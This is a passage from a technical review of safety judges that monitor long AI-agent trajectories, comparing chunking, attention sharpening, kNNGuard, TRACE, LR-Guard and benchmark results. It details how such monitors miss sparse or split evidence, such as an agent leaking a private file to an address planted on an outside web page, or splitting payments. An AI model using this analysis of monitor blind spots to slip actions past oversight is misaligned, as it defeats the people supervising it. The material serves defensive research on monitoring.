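where q_c is the rate with the link and q_z the rate without it. Take requests that should be denied, with q_c at 90% and q_z at 10%. If the link survives half the time, the reader denies 50% of them. If it survives a quarter of the time, the figure is 30%. In the model, σ falls exponentially as lines accumulate, at a speed that depends on the reader.

Because results depend on which model reads the input, an average across models may not describe any one of them, and an operator needs to test the particular judge it plans to use. In Xu's leak tests, two of seven models collapsed on long trajectories and the others did not, so the average declined smoothly although no individual model did. Chen and colleagues' average covers losses of unsafe recall as different as 15 points for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and 86 points for WildGuard.

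### When the reference examples are too short

Long inputs can also harm a judge that doesn't generate a written verdict. kNNGuard compares a model's activations on a new prompt with its activations on 100 stored examples, half allowed and half rejected. It uses the last token's activations in nine layers of the model. In each layer, it takes a vote among the 13 most similar examples, weighted by similarity. A second branch does the same with vectors from a small text encoder. This requires no classifier training, and an operator can change the policy by changing the examples.

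Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested the method with two models of about 4 billion parameters and measured AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and unlike recall, it does not depend on a threshold. On harmful content, the activation branch scored 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000. On a second task, detecting answers that a source passage does not support, its score fell from 0.994 to 0.556.

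Ronchetti traces the decline to three causes. Activations at the last token shift as a text gets longer, so a long prompt, safe or not, resembles none of the short examples. The text encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, which on the second task cut off the question and answer in every long input. Finally, a single list of numbers at the end of a text has to represent thousands of tokens, which dilutes any local sign of harm.

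Two fixes address the first and third causes. One adds a separate set of long examples for long inputs. The other scores the activations at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores. The table shows the activation branch's AUROC on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens.

| Version | Harmful content | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Long examples for long inputs | 0.722 | 0.607 |
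| Long examples and a score every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.562 |

The improvement on harmful content takes almost no extra compute, as with other probes. The second column shows where the method fails. The answer comes after the source passage, at the end of the input, so activations at earlier positions cannot reflect whether the two agree. The same would happen in the customer-file leak, where a score taken at turn 90 cannot reflect the offence because the agent has not yet sent the email.

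The long prompts about harmful content were also easier than they appear. The harmful subject ran through the whole prompt, so they do not test whether a classifier can find sparse evidence. The text encoder did about equally well on the first, middle and last sections. With the original short examples, the branch that read only the first 256 tokens scored 0.785, compared with 0.554 for the branch that processed everything. On the unsupported-answer task, the short and long examples came from different datasets, so part of that decline may reflect a change of subject rather than length.

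### Judging chunks separately

If dilution causes most of the misses, one fix is to split the input into chunks, judge each one separately, and flag the whole input if any chunk is unsafe. An unsafe passage of 100 words is 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 20% of a 512-word chunk. Chen and colleagues tried chunks of 64 to 512 words. Their final system first judges the whole input. If the input is judged safe, the system looks up the best chunk size for inputs of that length and judges the chunks.

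On two sets of long attack prompts, this raised the average recall of six classifiers from 73.6% to 100% on one set and from 65.0% to 81.3% on the other. The gain varied by classifier. NemotronGuardV3 improved by an average of 40 points across five test sets, while PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, did not improve.

The two attack sets contain no safe texts, so they can't be used to measure false alarms, the main drawback of judging text in chunks. False alarms become more common with every added chunk, as they do on longer inputs for probes that use their highest score. The table shows the average false-alarm rate when the same six classifiers judged every text in chunks, with the number of chunks in brackets.

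| Length of text | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 1,024 words | 30.8% (16) | 16.6% (2) |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

Real logs would probably produce more false alarms than this, because Chen and colleagues had removed every piece of filler that any of their screening classifiers flagged, and nobody screens an agent's log in this way. If the judges' errors were independent, the rise from 14.2% to 34.9% with 512-word chunks implies that they flagged only about 0.4% of filler chunks. At 2% per chunk, they would flag nearly three-quarters of safe texts that were 64 chunks long. Even at 0.4%, they would flag about two-thirds of harmless runs as long as the customer-file example, which makes 264 chunks.

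Chunking also has a limit that a better judge can't remove. For the judge to connect the three decisive turns of the leak, one chunk would have to cover 169 of the 180 turns, so overlapping the chunks doesn't help.

The rule for combining verdicts makes this worse. In a simplified version of the leak, the agent opens a private file and emails an address that came from an outside page. Only the combination is an offence, since the agent is also allowed to email a brochure to a new supplier.

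| Run | Opens private file | Emails outside address | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | safe |
| B | no | yes | safe |
| C | yes | yes | unsafe |

Suppose the two parts always fall in different chunks, and each looks the same in every run that contains it. To flag run C, the judge must flag at least one of the two chunks. If it flags the first, it also flags run A, and if it flags the second, it also flags run B. A rule that flags a run if any chunk is unsafe cannot test whether both parts are present, which compositional evidence requires. Hong and colleagues raise the same objection to classifiers that check one turn at a time. In one of Yang and colleagues' test cases, three payments of $3,100 each look ordinary in their own chunks, but their total is the violation.

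Combining the chunks more carefully might reduce the false alarms. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) uses a parser based on rhetorical structure theory, a linguistic account of how parts of a text relate, for example as a claim and its elaboration. The parser arranges the segments of a long reply by these relations. An existing classifier scores each segment, and the system combines the scores step by step through the structure to estimate the probability that the whole reply is harmful. Like chunking, the method needs no new training.

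Zhang and Wan report that the method consistently improved detection on long inputs across several classifiers and test sets, and significantly reduced false alarms. That reduction is an advantage over flagging on any one chunk, since a dangerous-sounding sentence may be harmless as part of a warning or a news report. The method suits essays and explanations better than agent logs, though. A file at turn 12 and an attachment at turn 180 are connected by the movement of data, which a parser of rhetorical relations isn't designed to record. If the classifier scores each segment alone, it also never compares the two passages directly.

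### Sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues' second repair leaves the input whole and changes how the model distributes its attention. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. In the six classifiers, the top 5% of heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention on the needle, the unsafe passage. The heads that most consistently favoured the needle over the filler were mostly in the middle and later layers. Developers had built the classifiers from general models that already had largely the same heads, and safety training made those heads more selective.

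Sharpening divides the scores in these heads by a temperature τ below 1 before converting them into weights. Larger differences between scores produce more concentrated weights. With the invented scores used earlier (5 for the unsafe token and 0 for each filler token), a τ of 0.5 has this effect:

| Filler tokens | Normal weight on the unsafe token | Sharpened weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% |
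| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |

The method needs no labels, but it works only when the head already scores the evidence above the filler. If the head gives its highest score to irrelevant text, sharpening increases the weight on that text instead.

The next table compares the two repairs on texts not used for tuning, with results averaged over six classifiers. F1 is the harmonic mean of unsafe recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The recall figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages of F1 and precision.

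| Measure | Unmodified judge | With chunking | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on unsafe texts | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| Unsafe recall (approximate) | 53% | 84% | 71% |
| False alarms | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

F1 makes chunking look better than it would in most deployments, where unsafe texts are rarer, because more than half of the test texts are unsafe. If 1,000 texts arrive and 10 are unsafe, the unmodified judge catches about 5 of them with 168 false alarms. Chunking catches about 8 with 291 false alarms, and sharpening catches about 7 with 217. An operator with few reviewers might well prefer sharpening.

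However, sharpening helps less than chunking on the longest texts. At 32,768 words, the best sharpening setting raised average F1 from 40% to 56%, whereas the best chunk size raised it to 78%. Sharpening also requires access to the model's internal computations, so it can't be used with judges that are available only through another company's service. The judge does still read the whole input, so turns 12, 90 and 180 remain available together. No one has tested whether stronger attention to individually suspicious passages would help a judge connect three innocent-looking ones.

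### Reminders, training and repeated checks

With large general models, the easiest fixes change the instructions. After each tool call, Martin and Roger inserted a reminder for the monitor to look for malicious actions. They had noticed that models could identify an obvious dangerous action if the transcript stopped just after it, which suggested that the models had the skill but lost track of their task. The reminders improved detection of obvious actions, but not of subtle ones with 300,000 benign tokens on either side. Letting the models reason for longer usually improved detection too, though it didn't help GPT-5.4 in one test.

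Training has given mixed results so far. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts with one-line dangerous actions inserted. The model became much better at a very similar test, but its improvement on subtler actions was not statistically significant. They also trained it on artificial office records, such as a company spending log with a policy on who needed approval for what. This helped slightly with the one-line actions but made the model worse on the subtler ones. A judge may learn to notice an out-of-place command without getting better at following a long record.

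Another fix is to check the transcript several times during the run, each time reading everything up to that point. A dangerous action may then be near the end of the text the judge reads, and Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks can improve detection. But this brings back some of the rereading. Checking an 800,000-token run every 100,000 tokens means reading 3.6 million tokens, 4.5 times as many as a single reading at the end.

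Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. In the customer-file leak, a check right after turn 180 would put the email at the end of the input, where judges tend to do best. But turns 12 and 90 would still be far back in the transcript, and the judge would have to connect them with the address in the email.

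## Judging the raw input with a compressed reference

A judge that reads only the raw trajectory still has to find turns 12 and 90 among 180,000 tokens when it checks the customer-file leak right after the email. In TRACE, the dual-input system built by Hong and colleagues, one network first condenses the whole trajectory into 16 latent vectors. A second network then reads the trajectory together with those vectors and gives the verdict. The vectors contain no facts that aren't already in the trajectory, so they can help only by changing how the second network uses the text.

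### From trajectory to verdict

The first network is called the Compressor and the second the Reader. Both start as copies of the same general model or safety classifier, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. A trajectory goes through five steps:

1. The text becomes a sequence of embeddings, E, with one list of numbers for each token (2,560 numbers in the 4-billion-parameter models and 4,096 in the larger ones).
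2. A linear projection, which is multiplication by a matrix, converts E to the Compressor's format. Sixteen query tokens go on the end. These are learned lists of numbers that correspond to no words and are the same for every trajectory.
3. The Compressor processes the sequence. Its hidden states (the numbers it computes in its last layer) at the 16 query positions form S.
4. A second projection converts S to the Reader's format, and S goes on the end of the original E.
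5. The Reader processes the longer sequence. A linear head takes the hidden state at the final position, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A sigmoid function turns the sum into the probability that the run is unsafe.

In symbols, with a semicolon where one sequence follows another:

S = last 16 hidden states of Compressor([W_in · E; q_1, …, q_16])

Y = [E; W_out · S]

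p̂ = σ(w · h_end(Reader(Y))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here q_1 to q_16 are the query tokens, W_in and W_out are the projections, h_end is the final hidden state, and w holds the head's weights. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, the threshold for flagging the run, and a sum of 2.2 gives 90%.

For a trajectory of 32,000 tokens, S has one vector for every 2,000 tokens. Hong and colleagues chose vectors over a written summary because a model would have to write the summary one token at a time and fit all the evidence into those words. The Compressor produces S in a single pass, and training can adjust S directly in response to wrong verdicts.

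### What training changes

The training data gives one label for each trajectory, y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y · log p̂ + (1 − y) · log(1 − p̂)]

For an unsafe run, the loss is 0.11 if the predicted probability of "unsafe" is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 2.30 if it is 10%. The error signal passes back from the head through the Reader into the Compressor. Nobody marks the passages that made a run unsafe, so the Compressor must learn what to keep from the labels alone.

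Training leaves most of the weights in both networks frozen, or unchanged. The Compressor is trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small trainable correction to a large frozen matrix. TRACE applies these corrections to two of the matrices that each layer uses to compute attention. The counts below are calculated from the dimensions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Part | In training | Trained parameters |
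|---|---|---|
| Compressor: original model | frozen | 0 |
| Compressor: LoRA corrections | trained | 5,898,240 |
| Compressor: 16 query tokens | trained | 40,960 |
| Reader: original model | frozen | 0 |
| Linear head | trained | 2,560 |

The total matches the 5.94 million that Hong and colleagues report for their 4-billion-parameter models. They report 8.46 million for their 8-billion-parameter models. Ordinary fine-tuning, their main comparison, updates all 4 or 8 billion parameters.

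This leaves no room in the reported total for the two projections. A full projection between two lists of 2,560 numbers has 6.55 million weights, which is more than that total, and the paper's list of trained parts also omits the projections. Either the projections stay fixed during training or the count leaves them out. If they stay fixed, the LoRA corrections must correct for more, because the Compressor's final hidden states have to work as input to a Reader built to take word embeddings.

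### Questions put to the text

The Reader uses causal attention, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Because S comes after the trajectory, the tokens of turns 12, 90 and 180 cannot draw on it. The Reader's weights are also frozen, so it represents those turns exactly as the original model would without any safety training. S therefore cannot mark the file at turn 12 as the one that will leak.

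S can influence what the Reader retrieves. In each layer, the S positions score the earlier tokens and take in more from those with higher scores. S depends on the trajectory, so the scores can too. This makes S act like a set of questions about this particular run. For the leak, one might be roughly "where did the recipient's address come from?", although the vectors need not correspond to any question a person would ask.

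A more specific question can make up for some dilution. Suppose that, in the attention formula from the previous section, a general question gives the decisive token a score of 5 and each of 10,000 filler tokens a score of 0. The decisive token then gets 1.5% of the weight. If a more specific question raises its score to 9, it gets 45%. With 100,000 filler tokens, those weights fall to 0.15% and 7.5%.

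In an ordinary judge, too, what the final position collects in one layer affects what it attends to in the next. But TRACE's Reader has the result of a complete earlier pass available in its first layer. Some of any improvement could therefore come from reading the text twice, regardless of whether the first pass is compressed into 16 vectors. A raw-only judge with two passes would be a useful control, but Hong and colleagues did not include one among their baselines.

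They justify placing S after the trajectory with a short proof that the final position can draw on both. The alternative they consider, adding an explicit decision token after S, gives the same access. They did not test placing S before the trajectory, where every token could use it and the Reader might represent turn 12 differently from the start.

Putting S at the front would take more computation in live monitoring, because the Reader would have to process the whole trajectory again whenever S changed. With S at the end, both networks can save their work on earlier turns and process only the new text and 16 extra positions at each new turn.

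### The case for two inputs

Hong and colleagues argue that S gathers cues scattered across the trajectory. The query tokens come after the last turn, so they can draw on the whole trajectory. When evidence is sparse, the few decisive cues should end up in a few of the 16 vectors while the others stay dormant. When evidence is compositional, different query tokens should pick up different passages, and the later layers should combine them. This is a plausible account of what attention can do, but they report no measurements of what the individual vectors hold.

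The Compressor also has to read the long input, up to 32,000 tokens, so its query tokens face the same dilution as any other judge. Training can make them better at picking out risky passages, but turn 90 of the leak looks like any other web page. If the Compressor misses it, S may not direct the Reader's attention to it. The paper doesn't test how well S preserves decisive passages as the input grows.

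The two networks may also miss the same things, since they start as copies of one model. S would then add little, because it helps most where it covers what the Reader misses. Using a different model as the Compressor might reduce the overlap, but the published experiments always use the same backbone for both.

The raw trajectory is included to supply details that S drops. This is in principle the best supported of the arguments, because 16 vectors can't reliably preserve every address and file name in 180 turns. If S records only that a private file may have gone to an outsider, the Reader can still look up who supplied the address and, in the harmless version of the run, find the user's request at turn 1.

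Even with access to the raw text, TRACE can fail to use a decisive detail. In one run, an agent called a smart contract to create a digital collectible, as the user had asked, and the tool's reply showed that 0.5 ether had been transferred. Hong and colleagues count the run as unsafe because the payment was irreversible and the agent had not asked for confirmation. TRACE passed the run even though the raw text included the decisive line. The Reader has no safety training, so a detail like this affects the verdict only if S draws it out and the head gives it weight.

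Their remaining argument compares the timing of TRACE with that of MAGE, the note-keeping system that Wang and colleagues later renamed ShadowMem. MAGE has to decide at turn 13 whether to record a routine file read in its note, whereas TRACE computes S after it has the whole trajectory, including the email at turn 180 that shows why the file matters. This is a real advantage for an auditor examining a finished run.

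A live monitor gains less because at turn 90 it has no access to turn 180, just like a note-keeper. It can still compute a new S from the complete history at each turn, which a note-keeper cannot do. The paper leaves compressing a trajectory that is still growing to future work.

The advantage also disappears when a run exceeds the input limit. Hong and colleagues cap the trajectory at 32,000 tokens for every method they test, and the run in the leak example is more than five times as long. At 1,000 tokens a turn, the cap covers 32 turns. If an operator kept the most recent 32, the input would begin at turn 149, and neither network would receive turn 12 or turn 90. Splitting the run into windows would bring back the problem with chunks, unless something carried information from one window to the next.

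### Why 16 vectors

To choose the size of S, Hong and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 vectors with three models on three sets of agent trajectories. Accuracy was lowest at the smallest sizes and generally highest around 16. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B on Pre-Ex-Bench, a set of partly synthetic agent plans, where accuracy fell sharply at 32 vectors and then peaked at 64.

They explain the general pattern with the information bottleneck: too few vectors cannot hold all the scattered evidence, while too many let the model learn shortcuts and quirks of the training data. This explanation fits the exception poorly, since extra capacity should not hurt at 32 vectors and help at 64. Random variation between training runs may partly explain the exception, as TRACE's main result on that benchmark has a margin of about ±2 points.

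Storage capacity is also unlikely to be the limit. In an 8-billion-parameter model, each vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so even two vectors could in principle hold 131,072 bits, and the label takes only one. The number of vectors probably matters more for how easily the Compressor learns to use them than for storage. The Reader uses each vector as a separate question, and two may be too few for a run with several things to check.

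The extra computation is little reason to stop at 16 vectors. Going to 64 would add 48 positions to an input of up to 32,000, an increase of 0.15%. The choice therefore depends on accuracy, and the test material was mostly much shorter than the runs TRACE is meant for. In R-Judge, another of the three sets, the average trajectory has only two or three turns. Hong and colleagues expect harder and more varied data to need more vectors, so 16 is a reasonable default for these benchmarks but is untested on a run of 180 turns.

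### Time, memory and an unreadable reference

The figures for resource use come from tests on one graphics processor, processing one input at a time. AgentAuditor, in the last row, is a judge that looks up safety guidelines before it decides.

| System | Time per input | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned raw-only judge | 155 ms | 15.4 GB |
| MAGE (later ShadowMem) | 167 ms | 16.8 GB |
| TRACE | 183 ms | 31.9 GB |
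| AgentAuditor | 423 ms | 22.1 GB |

TRACE takes 18% longer than the fine-tuned judge and needs about twice the memory because it loads two 8-billion-parameter models. At two bytes per parameter, each model's weights take up 15 to 16 gigabytes.

The same arithmetic suggests that the test inputs were short. A model like Qwen3-8B stores intermediate results for every token it reads, and these take up nearly 5 gigabytes at 32,000 tokens. The totals in the table have room for only a small part of that. A second full pass should also nearly double the computation on a long input, where reading takes most of the time. The gap on long trajectories should therefore be well above 18%. Hong and colleagues give no input length for these measurements, which they present as diagnostics, and they don't claim that TRACE is efficient to run.

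People cannot read S, which the paper lists among its limitations. If TRACE flags the customer-file run, a reviewer receives a probability and 16 lists of numbers. The reviewer still has the full trajectory but no indication of which of the 180 turns to open. MAGE's note is text, so if it mentions a confidential file and an outside recipient, a reviewer can check both, though the note can be wrong.

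### Latent reasoning in a single network

Both the doubled memory and the unreadable reference can be avoided. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a classifier for user prompts that puts 32 learned tokens after the prompt and processes everything in one pass. Eight tokens stand for the most plausible innocent reading of the prompt, eight for the most plausible harmful reading, and 16 for the comparison between them. The model then writes its verdict with access to both the prompt and the 32 processed tokens.

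LR-Guard learned this from a "teacher" model that writes out both readings and the comparison in words. Training pushes the hidden states of each group of tokens towards those of the matching part of the teacher's text. TRACE assigns no such roles to its vectors and trains them only on the final label.

A second set of LoRA corrections can turn the hidden states back into readable reasoning on request. Both sets share one frozen model. TRACE could probably save memory in a similar way, since its Compressor and Reader differ mainly in the LoRA corrections. One copy of the model could do both jobs, with the corrections on for the first pass and off for the second.

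When handling one prompt at a time, the teacher takes 9.8 seconds to produce a full answer with written reasoning. LR-Guard takes 0.5 seconds, or 2.8 seconds if it also reconstructs the reasoning. LR-Guard's F1 score stayed within 1.5 points of the teacher's in all nine combinations of training and test data, and was higher in six.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the learned tokens affect the verdict. They replaced the tokens' hidden states with those from another prompt that the model had classified correctly. States from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, while states from a prompt with the same label raised it on average. The verdict therefore depends on information in the tokens.

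The readable version deserves more caution because the model learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and writes it after the verdict. The text may closely match what the teacher would have written without being the reason for the decision. The tests also used mostly short prompts and no agent trajectories. They show that a classifier can reason in latent vectors with little compute, but they don't establish whether one pass is enough to connect three turns of a long run.

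### Originals for the present, notes for the past

A classifier can also keep only the newest part of the input in its original form and use notes for everything before it. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, use this arrangement to label their training videos, but their finished video safety classifier works differently. The research poster for *SafeWatch* can give the impression that the classifier uses it too, because a diagram there has the labels "Next frame" and "Summary of previous frames".

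To label the videos, they divide each one into events. One model proposes a label and an explanation for an event, other models support or oppose the proposal, and a stronger model decides whether the models agree. The agreed description goes into a memory that the models receive when they label the next event.

One of their examples shows how the notes could help. In the second event of a surveillance video, a man walks slowly past a parked bicycle and glances around. The models label the event harmless but record that he might be preparing a theft. In the third event, he pulls at the bicycle. Someone who saw only this event might take him for the owner, but the models label it as stealing.

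People then checked samples from 3,247 batches of labelled videos and rejected 13.8% of the batches at first review. This review checked the finished labels, so it does not measure how much the notes contributed. The arrangement also has the usual weakness of a running note.

The finished SafeWatch classifier reads one compressed version of the whole video. A small network divides the video into events, and the classifier takes one frame from each. It then scores every patch of every frame for relevance to each safety policy and discards those with low scores. Chen, Pinto and colleagues could remove up to 90% of the visual tokens and lose less than 1% in performance, whereas removing tokens at random seriously reduced a comparison model's performance. This is a good result for policy-guided compression, but the classifier cannot go back to a frame it has skipped, so it belongs with the designs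 that judge only a compressed version.

ChatGPT uses a method closer to this one. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes when a conversation contains signs of a serious risk, such as suicide or violence against others. In a later conversation, ChatGPT can receive the relevant notes together with the current messages. A request that looks ordinary may then call for more care because of what the user said before. ChatGPT uses the notes to shape its own reply, without a separate judge.

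In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. It had also trained the model to use such context more carefully, so the notes may account for only part of the gain.

These improvements are weak evidence for TRACE's design in any case. The notes give ChatGPT information from earlier conversations that are missing from its input, which raises the best performance it could reach, while S contains only information from a trajectory that the Reader already has. The notes are also harder to verify than S. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an assistant that has only the note and the current conversation cannot check a doubtful claim against the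 original conversation.

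## What experiments show about the compressed reference

Hong and colleagues compared TRACE, which gives a judge both the raw trajectory and the 16 vectors, with a judge that reads only the trajectory, to test whether the compressed reference helps. TRACE did clearly better on one of three benchmarks and better by a handful of test records on the other two. They discuss no result for a judge that reads only the vectors, which would test whether the raw text matters too.

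### The three benchmarks

ASSEBench, from *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), contains 2,293 records of agents at work. In 817, the threat is an outside attack, such as a planted instruction. The other 1,476 concern harm the agent causes through its own poor judgment. People labelled every record safe or unsafe and flagged borderline cases, which have both a strict and a lenient label. Hong and colleagues used the lenient labels.

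R-Judge is smaller, with 569 records. Each contains a user's request followed by the agent's thoughts and actions and the feedback it received. According to *R-Judge* (2024), trained annotators labeled the records, cross-checked the labels and wrote a description of each risk. Luo and colleagues report an average of 2.6 turns and 206 words per record.

Pre-Ex-Bench tests whether a judge can spot a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out. Software creates its synthetic records by generating a harmless plan, inserting a risk of a chosen type, and filtering the results with another model.

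Hong and colleagues trained on 70% of each benchmark, used 15% for validation and tested on the remaining 15%. The test sizes below are inferred from the published percentages, which match whole numbers of records.

| Benchmark | Test records | Unsafe among them | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | about 359 | 42% | human annotators |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | about 256 | 41% | inserted risks |
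| R-Judge | about 87 | 52% | human annotators |

R-Judge is a weak test of TRACE, which is meant for long records. The average R-Judge record is 206 words, or about 275 tokens, so TRACE uses one vector for every 17 tokens. Records this short need little compression and contain little filler to dilute the evidence.

### TRACE against the other judges

The comparison judges all ran on the same underlying models as TRACE. The most important one is the fully fine-tuned raw-only judge. MAGE is the note-keeping system later renamed ShadowMem.

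AgentAuditor needs no training. It sorts past cases by scenario, type of risk and agent behaviour, picks about a tenth of them as representative, and has the model write out the reasoning that leads to each known label. For a new case, it retrieves the most similar worked examples and adds them to the prompt.

The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
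|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned raw-only judge | 80.17% | 90.49% | 92.39% |
| AgentAuditor | 80.82% | 69.84% | 78.64% |
| MAGE | 83.14% | 90.87% | 92.56% |
| TRACE | 91.57% | 92.06% | 93.40% |
| TRACE's lead over the fine-tuned judge | 11.40 points | 1.57 points | 1.01 points |
| The same lead in test records | about 41 | about 4 | about 1 |

TRACE's lead on ASSEBench is too large to attribute to chance. Its unsafe recall was 87.2%, compared with 64.5% for the fine-tuned judge. The accuracies imply that false alarms also fell from about 9% to about 5%, so TRACE did not raise recall simply by flagging more.

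The other two leads are no larger than the standard deviation of the fine-tuned judge's accuracy between training runs, which was 1.4 points on Pre-Ex-Bench and 2.0 on R-Judge. TRACE had the highest accuracy with all four main models on all three benchmarks, and these twelve wins together are stronger evidence than any one of the small leads. But the four models were tested on the same records, so the twelve results are not independent.

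AgentAuditor's scores probably depend partly on the size of the model. Luo and colleagues reached 96.1% on R-Judge when they used Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking instead of an 8-billion-parameter model. That is higher than any score in the table, but they may have tested on different records.

MAGE's scores need more caution. On R-Judge, Hong and colleagues report an unsafe recall of 78.91% and an accuracy of 92.56%. These figures cannot both be right, because about half the records are unsafe and missing 21% of them would alone put accuracy below 90%. With Qwen3-4B, MAGE's reported F1 on the same benchmark is higher than its reported recall allows, even at perfect precision. MAGE was also built to judge each pending action, whereas these benchmarks need one verdict per record, and Hong and colleagues say only that they followed the original implementation.

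### Models on which TRACE loses

An appendix adds results for older and smaller models. With the two Qwen2.5 models, TRACE performs much better on ASSEBench and Pre-Ex-Bench but worse on R-Judge.

| Model and judge | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 71.31% | 58.59% | 93.10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE | 84.40% | 70.70% | 86.05% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 71.59% | 57.81% | 90.80% |
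| Qwen2.5-7B, TRACE | 89.97% | 90.62% | 80.46% |

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning can stay competitive on smaller models and less stable datasets. They also suggest that short records contain less distant evidence to gather, which fits the losses on R-Judge.

TRACE's wins on Pre-Ex-Bench are less impressive than they look. A judge that passed every record would score about 58.6%. The two fine-tuned judges scored almost exactly that and caught 4% and 1% of the unsafe records, so TRACE's 33-point lead with the 7-billion-parameter model is over a judge that had learned almost nothing. Every method had one pass through the training data, at the same learning rate unless otherwise noted. A rate that suits TRACE's few million new parameters may not suit training all of a model's several billion, and the published training details list no separate search for the best settings.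 The same problem could explain some of TRACE's advantage on the larger models.

### An earlier paper with the same scores

*DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, April 2026) presented a very similar system two months before TRACE, and the two papers share five authors. Like TRACE, DRAFT condenses a trajectory into latent vectors and puts them after the original text. The main difference is that DRAFT trains LoRA corrections in the second network, which it calls the Reasoner, while TRACE calls this network the Reader and leaves it frozen.

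DRAFT's accuracies with Qwen3-8B are 91.57% on ASSEBench and 92.06% on the synthetic plans, which it calls AuraGen. Both match TRACE's to two decimal places, though two systems that train different parts would normally get slightly different scores. Several of DRAFT's error cases are also the same as TRACE's, with DRAFT named as the judge. TRACE does not cite DRAFT.

Some scores have different labels in the two papers.

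| Score | Label in Hong and colleagues | Label in Wang, Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70.82% on ASSEBench | random query tokens | Reasoner removed |
| 47.93% on R-Judge | compressed reference removed | raw-only judge trained with LoRA |
| 81.06% on ASSEBench, Qwen2.5-3B | MAGE | DRAFT's Extractor only |

The last row is one of several like it. In the appendix table of older and smaller models, every score that TRACE's paper gives for MAGE also appears in DRAFT's tables as a score for part of DRAFT. The appendix table therefore can't be used as evidence about note-keeping.

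The top row matters more. If DRAFT's label is the right one, 70.82% is roughly what a trained compressor achieves with an untrained reader, the arrangement TRACE's paper describes. That arrangement would then score below the fine-tuned raw-only judge. DRAFT's own evidence is mixed, though, because with Llama-3.1-8B the Extractor-only version scored 90.81% on ASSEBench, higher than the complete system's 89.69%. The main results are still evidence about a judge with both inputs, but they do not settle whether its reader can stay frozen.

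### What the controls isolate

Taken with the labels in TRACE's paper, the controls address different explanations for the gain.

Using random query tokens tests whether the Compressor needs learned queries or just 16 extra positions to compute in. With random tokens, accuracy was 70.82% on ASSEBench, about 21 points below the full system, and 81.94% on Pre-Ex-Bench, about 10 points below, so extra positions alone do not account for the gain. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the description does not specify whether Hong and colleagues inserted the random tokens after training or retrained the Compressor with them. In the first case, the LoRA corrections were applied to queries that were not used in training. With retraining, the corrections could have adapted, and the drop would be better evidence of the value of learned queries.

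Removing the reference had the largest effect. Accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.40% to 47.93%, slightly below the 50% expected from a coin toss, and Hong and colleagues conclude that the reference is critical. But almost all of TRACE's trainable parameters are in the Compressor. Without it, only the linear head can be trained, and that has 4,096 of the reported 8.46 million trained parameters. The control therefore removes nearly all the safety training along with the reference.

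The fine-tuned raw-only judge, which had the same text and underlying model but no reference, scored 92.39% on R-Judge. Compared with that judge, the reference adds about 1 point, so most of the roughly 45-point fall comes from the lost training.

DRAFT attributes the same score to a raw-only judge trained with LoRA, but that does not support the conclusion either. Such a judge would match TRACE well in the number of trained parameters, but this one caught only 12% of the unsafe records, so it too had hardly learned the task. With Qwen2.5-3B, a raw-only judge's accuracy on ASSEBench was 50.56% before LoRA training and 50.14% after. Neither paper includes a well-trained raw-only judge of this size.

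The swap and shuffle controls are more informative because they change only S, the set of 16 vectors, in the trained system. In the swap, the Reader receives a trajectory with the vectors from another record that has the same label and a length within 20% of the original. In the shuffle, it receives the trajectory with its own vectors in random order. Hong and colleagues repeated each change five times per record on Pre-Ex-Bench.

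| Vectors given to the Reader | Accuracy | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, in order | 92.06% | 89.27% |
| Its own, shuffled | 86.31% | 81.42% |
| Another trajectory's | 82.48% | 76.18% |

Swapping S only between records with the same label makes the test stronger. If the Compressor had worked out the verdict and stored it in S for the Reader to copy, the swap would have left average accuracy about the same. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points, so the verdict must depend on how S relates to the trajectory. This is the best evidence in the paper that the system uses both inputs.

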